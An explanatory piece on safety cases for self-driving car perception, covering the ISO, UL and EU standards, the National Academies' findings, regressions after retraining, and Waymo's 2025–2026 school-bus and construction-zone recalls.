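Engineers still have an incomplete map of the boundary after measuring, searching and monitoring, and they must decide whether the car may drive anyway. They set out their reasons in a safety case, which breaks a claim about safety into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Reviewers then look for claims that the evidence doesn't fully support.

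### A safety case for one claim

Suppose the claim is that the car stops in time for a pedestrian standing in its lane at night. The ODD is dry, mapped city streets at up to 15 m/s. The car has the brakes from the earlier example, plus a forward radar that can brake without the perception model. The argument could look like this:

| Step | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car stops if the detector finds the pedestrian in any of the first five frames after she comes within 25 metres | Braking calculation, repeated on a track | Slow brakes, worn tyres |
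| 2. The list of night conditions covers what the car will meet | Coverage of condition pairs, driving logs, crash reports | Conditions nobody has listed |
| 3. In the listed conditions, the detector almost always finds her in time | Staged approaches with labelled recordings | Failures too rare for the number of tests |
| 4. No pocket of failures lies between the tested conditions | Search in simulation, with boundary pairs repeated on a track | Narrow pockets, simulator errors |
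| 5. Slight changes to the image do not make the detector lose her | Tests with noise and small shifts | No proof for a full-sized detector |
| 6. If the detector misses her, the radar brakes | Approaches in which the detector has failed | Causes that affect both sensors |

To put numbers on steps 3 and 6, suppose the team stages 30,000 approaches in the same mix of listed conditions as on the road, and the detector passes every one. By the rule of three, its failure rate in those conditions is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The team also provokes 300 detector failures, and the radar stops the car each time, so by the same rule the radar fails in fewer than 1 in 100 detector failures. Both would then fail in fewer than one in a million approaches.

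The team tested the radar only where the detector had already failed, so this multiplication doesn't require the two to fail independently. But the provoked failures must resemble natural ones. If the team provoked them by covering the camera, the radar's result does not apply to a pedestrian who is hard for both sensors to detect, such as one standing beside a metal barrier.

The gap in step 2 is much larger. Suppose one approach in 1,000 involves a condition missing from the list, and the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those. That adds one failure in 10,000 approaches, which is 100 times the limit for all the listed conditions together. Staging more tests of the listed conditions would not reduce it. The team can use the Good–Turing estimate to work out from its driving logs how common new conditions are. If 100,000 logged approaches include 100 kinds of situation that occurred only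 once, about one future approach in 1,000 will be of a new kind, but the team cannot tell from the logs how the car will perform in it.

A safety case should state this gap and what the team is doing about it. One option is to lower the speed limit at night. At 12 m/s the detector can miss ten frames instead of four, and this extra margin also helps in unlisted conditions that only delay detection. If a condition prevents detection altogether, the car needs a sensor without the same weakness, or it has to stay off roads where that condition is likely.

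### What the standards ask for

Three standards guide this work, and all are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. ISO 21448 deals with hazards in a system in which nothing is broken. ISO (2022) defines its goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or in the system's performance. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which examples from a pedestrian detector can illustrate:

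| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian under a street lamp, whom the detector finds in every test | Dense fog, in which the detector fails and the car may not drive |
| Unknown | A costume nobody has tested but the detector would handle | A yellow raincoat, before anyone notices that the detector misses it |

Testing turns unknown scenarios into known ones. Engineers then fix the system's behaviour in the unsafe ones or exclude them from the ODD. *Automotive Industry Insights* from ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, describes the goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low chance of meeting unknown unsafe ones.

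A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a system reaction that can lead to a hazard. In the raincoat example, the yellow clothing is the triggering condition and the detector's weakness with yellow is the insufficiency. Separating the two helps engineers choose a remedy. They can retrain the detector to remove the insufficiency, but they cannot keep yellow raincoats off public streets. With fog, they can instead keep the car away from the triggering condition.

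Under ISO 21448, developers must specify acceptance criteria for the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the repairs. They must then evaluate that risk separately for known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The standard does not set a figure that every car must meet.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for learned components. It treats a dataset much like a part of the car, with its own safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. For the night-time claim, a requirement might be that the dataset contain 2,000 labelled pedestrians in dark clothing, more than 20 metres away. Verification would check that the dataset contains them and that the labels are right, and validation would check that they resemble the people on the streets where the car will drive. The specification also covers how to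 combine quantitative targets with qualitative arguments, re-evaluate the safety argument periodically, and approve a model again after retraining.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself. It requires a structured argument and an independent assessment, and it has a long list of hazards that the developer must either address or justify leaving out. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the case is false. For step 3, an indicator could be the share of night approaches in which the detector needs more than two frames to find a pedestrian. If that share rises in service, the team has to reopen the argument, even if no one has been hurt.

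UL 4600 also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer. So none of the three standards gives a universal number for residual risk, and two companies could follow all three and accept very different risks. A single figure would be easier to enforce, but for very rare failures no company could show by testing that it had met the figure, as the calculations for road testing show.

### The National Academies on learned components

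The 2025 report by the National Academies explains why a perception model cannot support a safety case by itself. The best image classifier it considers is 97.0% accurate, so its error rate is 3%. That is 30 million times the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that the report calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems.

That ratio overstates a car's shortfall, because the 3% applies to single everyday photographs, while a car has many frames and several sensors with which to detect a pedestrian. But adding models alone would not make up the shortfall, because models that do the same task tend to make the same errors.

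The National Academies conclude that learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, because the statistics behind them underweight rare events. They want components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions. That goal is distant, since their research agenda describes verification methods as "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models.

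In the meantime, the National Academies expect learned components to keep making errors and ask engineers to design the rest of the system to account for them. One protection is a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs, but it works only if the training data vary in all the ways that new inputs will. They point out that nobody can check this assumption before deployment, so a monitor cannot fully close the gap in step 2.

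The National Academies attribute part of the problem to a difference between professions. Safety engineers expect a written specification for each component, but a learned component's specification is its training examples. Machine-learning researchers mostly evaluate a model in isolation, and the National Academies found little literature or engineering practice on evaluating learned components in service. They also call for an independent body to analyse the causes of incidents, including near misses.

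### What regulators require

In the United States, no federal agency approves a self-driving system before it goes into service. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but none of those standards sets a limit on perception errors in self-driving cars. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and it can investigate defects and demand a recall. States can add their own rules, such as California's permit requirements.

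NHTSA can ask for evidence about perception once it has opened an investigation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), on the behaviour of Waymo's vehicles around school buses, NHTSA asked the company how its system detects and classifies stopped buses, what part remote staff play and how many stopped buses each vehicle had encountered. The last figure would let investigators calculate a failure rate per encounter. A company that doesn't answer faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

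A 2024 federal rule on automatic emergency braking comes closer to a perception requirement. It includes track tests in which a car must brake for a pedestrian dummy in the dark, and it gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. But a few standard tests with a dummy do not show where the boundary lies for real people in other clothing and positions.

The European Union requires advance approval for fully automated vehicles. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer must document its safety case, pass an audit and tests, and report on safety in service. It must also define acceptance criteria for the residual risk. The regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may justify another measure.

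At an average of 15 mph, that figure equals one death per 150 million miles. To support it with driving data alone, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours, or 450 million miles, without a death. Even Waymo's 271.3 million miles would not be enough, so a manufacturer also needs other evidence.

The most direct perception requirement is in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. For a system limited to 60 km/h, the manufacturer must declare how far ahead the sensors can detect other road users. This range must be at least 46 metres, and an independent test service checks it. A car braking from 60 km/h at 6 m/s² needs 23 metres to stop, so the remaining 23 metres allow about 1.4 seconds for detection and reaction. The system must also detect conditions that shorten its range and compensate for them. A manufacturer can meet these range requirements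 without knowing which unusual pedestrians its model would miss. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving, which centres on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised before use and holds them to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. It sets no separate limit for perception errors. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

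### Why retraining makes the map out of date

A map of the boundary describes one version of the software. Retraining can change parameters throughout a network, so a new version can break some inputs while it fixes others, even if its average score improves. An input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. Suppose a team tests both versions on the same 10,000 images:

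| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,100 | 200 |
| Old model wrong | 400 | 300 |

Accuracy rises from 93% to 95%, but these averages don't show that 200 of the new version's 500 errors, or 40%, are on images that the old version handled correctly. None of these errors appears on the old map. If the 400 repaired images mostly show distant parked cars and the 200 broken ones show nearby pedestrians, the new version is more dangerous despite its higher accuracy.

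When a change in training lowers a model's average accuracy, the size of the drop is the minimum share of images that flipped from right to wrong. In tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy under severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, so at least 30.4% of those images flipped. The true share could be higher, because any images that went from wrong to right would offset some of the flips in the average. To count the flips, a team needs the result for each image from both versions of the model.

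Parts of the safety case can be reused after retraining. The braking calculation in step 1 still holds if the brakes and speed limit are the same. The team can also run the new detector on the recordings of the 30,000 staged approaches. If it fails none that the old one passed, the rate of such regressions is below 1 in 10,000 in those conditions. This test is much cheaper than staging the approaches again, but it proves little if the team trained the new detector on those recordings.

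Recordings are also not enough if the update changes how the car drives. If the new version brakes earlier, the cameras would have taken different images from that moment on, so the team has to test it in simulation or on a track. Old boundary pairs are worth retesting, but the new model may fail elsewhere, so the search also has to start from new places. Monitors that use the model's internal features need new reference values, and any proof about the old parameters doesn't apply to the new ones.

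The National Academies warn that small changes to data, models or configuration can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. An update can cause a failure in a part of the system that nobody changed, as happened with Waymo's cars around school buses.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the children are clear. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. The main events were these:

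| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release that brought out the behaviour; most of the fleet receives it in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known case, in which a car slows to 5 mph and then passes the bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |
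| 12 January 2026 | Another car passes a bus in Austin, after a remote employee's wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to the August release, which changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. The software already had features that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on to clear the path.

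By this account, the fault was in prediction and planning. The cars had slowed or stopped for the bus, so perception had apparently worked. Comparing the old and new detectors image by image would not have revealed the fault. To catch it, Waymo would have needed to test the whole system in scenarios where a car had to keep waiting for a stopped bus.

Waymo's monitoring found the first case, and engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company finished the update 56 days after the first case. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions from that period. After the update, the car no longer prioritised clearing the way over waiting for the bus.

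Cameras on the Austin school district's buses had recorded 19 violations by 24 November, according to an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Robot Report describes a letter in which the district counted five incidents after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem. The district also made buses available so that Waymo could collect data on them. Education Week (2026) reported that the district's count still rose to 23 by late January.

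*Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* quotes Waymo telling Fox 7 Austin that its cars had "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path". According to the school district's letter, one car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. These accounts could both be accurate if the student had already left the car's path, but a stopped bus also warns drivers of children they cannot yet see.

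### Incidents after the fix

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident of 12 January, nearly two months after the update. On a clear morning, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

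Remote staff were part of the cause, because their wrong answer led directly to the violation. But the car sent the question in daylight and good weather, which suggests that its perception system had not determined whether the signals were active. If it had, the car could have been designed to keep waiting without remote help. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

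On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said its software fix was complete. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. The query will examine the fix and the causes of the later incidents, so NHTSA has not found that the fix failed.

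The fix could have greatly reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 15 incidents in the eight weeks before the update was complete and 18 in the next 36 school weeks. Most would have happened after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 73%. Waymo's fleet probably also drove more in the later period. The number of stopped buses the cars encountered would allow a fair comparison. NHTSA requested that number in 2025, but it is not public.

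The later incidents may also have other causes. Waymo's recall concerned cars that stopped or slowed and then moved again because they calculated that they were in the way. NHTSA's investigation covered any car that passed a school bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason. The update could have fixed the fault Waymo identified and left others that look the same from outside the car, including the one behind the January incident.

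Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it does not show that there were no violations, because police do not cite every one. The first known case, in September 2025, led to no citation. According to the filings, prediction and planning caused the original fault, and a remote employee's error was part of one later incident. The filings do not yet establish whether perception, planning or remote staff were responsible for the other incidents.

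### The construction-zone recall

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive there at speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). It named perception as a possible cause. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

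Waymo attributes the behaviour to giving too much weight to other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning error and the second a perception error, and the report does not give the number of cars that made each. The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, changed the car's priorities and made it slow down when it detected that it might be in a zone, which helps even when recognition is uncertain.

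Waymo also restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem. After the April events, it lifted the restrictions once it had introduced operational measures, such as better information about planned closures. Those measures did not prevent the May events, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the new software.

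### Restrict the cars, test them independently or rely on monitoring

School officials in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to restrict its ODD by not operating during school pick-up and drop-off hours. If those hours total three per school day, the request covers 540 hours over 180 school days, about 6% of all hours in the year. The January incident happened at 7:55 a.m., so a pause at those times would almost certainly have prevented it. Waymo accepted a restriction for freeways, which makes it harder to argue that a restriction around schools would have been unreasonable while the cause was still unclear.

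A restriction also has drawbacks, because some passengers would instead take a car with a human driver, and human drivers pass school buses too. Five other vehicles drove past the same bus on 12 January. When Waymo announced the recall, it defended its record with a similar comparison, telling Bloomberg Law that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (*Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025).

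That record is a good reason not to withdraw the whole fleet, but it is weak evidence about school buses. Children getting off a bus make up a tiny part of all encounters with pedestrians, so a serious fault in handling them would barely change the average. Twelve violations without a collision don't tell us much either, because they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as 22% per violation. The software fault was also present in all 3,067 cars, whereas one driver's bad habit affects one car.

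The independent testing that the National Academies want could reveal large regressions before the software reaches public roads, but it would be less able to detect rare failures. If an outside laboratory stages 300 encounters with school buses and the car passes them all, its failure rate is probably below 1%. But if 3,000 cars each meet one stopped bus per school day, a rate just under 1% would still allow nearly 30 violations a day. The laboratory would have to combine its track tests with replays of many thousands of recorded encounters, which only the company has. It should also keep some of its tests secret so that developers cannot train for them. Waiting for outside approval could also delay urgent repairs. A regulator could avoid this by letting a company restrict service or return to an earlier version immediately, and requiring the test only before full service resumes.

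Monitoring in service is far more precise, because the same 3,000 cars would record 300,000 encounters in 100 school days, but it exposes schoolchildren to any faults. A gradual release reduces the harm. Suppose an update causes a violation in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the company needs eight weeks, or 40 school days, to find and repair the fault. In that time, the cars would commit about 120 violations if all 3,000 had the update, but about six if only 150 had it. The smaller group would take roughly a week to produce the first violation, instead of a few hours of school traffic, so the company should also replay known hazards before it releases the update to any car.

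These measures work best together, and a company should choose how much of each to use based on the strength of the evidence. For a known hazard with an unexplained cause, such as the school buses in January 2026, a temporary restriction is the most defensible response. The company should lift it only after the car has passed tests of that hazard, preferably ones designed by somebody else. A company cannot target restrictions or tests at hazards that nobody has discovered, so for those it has to depend on gradual releases, monitoring and a car that slows down when its confidence is low.
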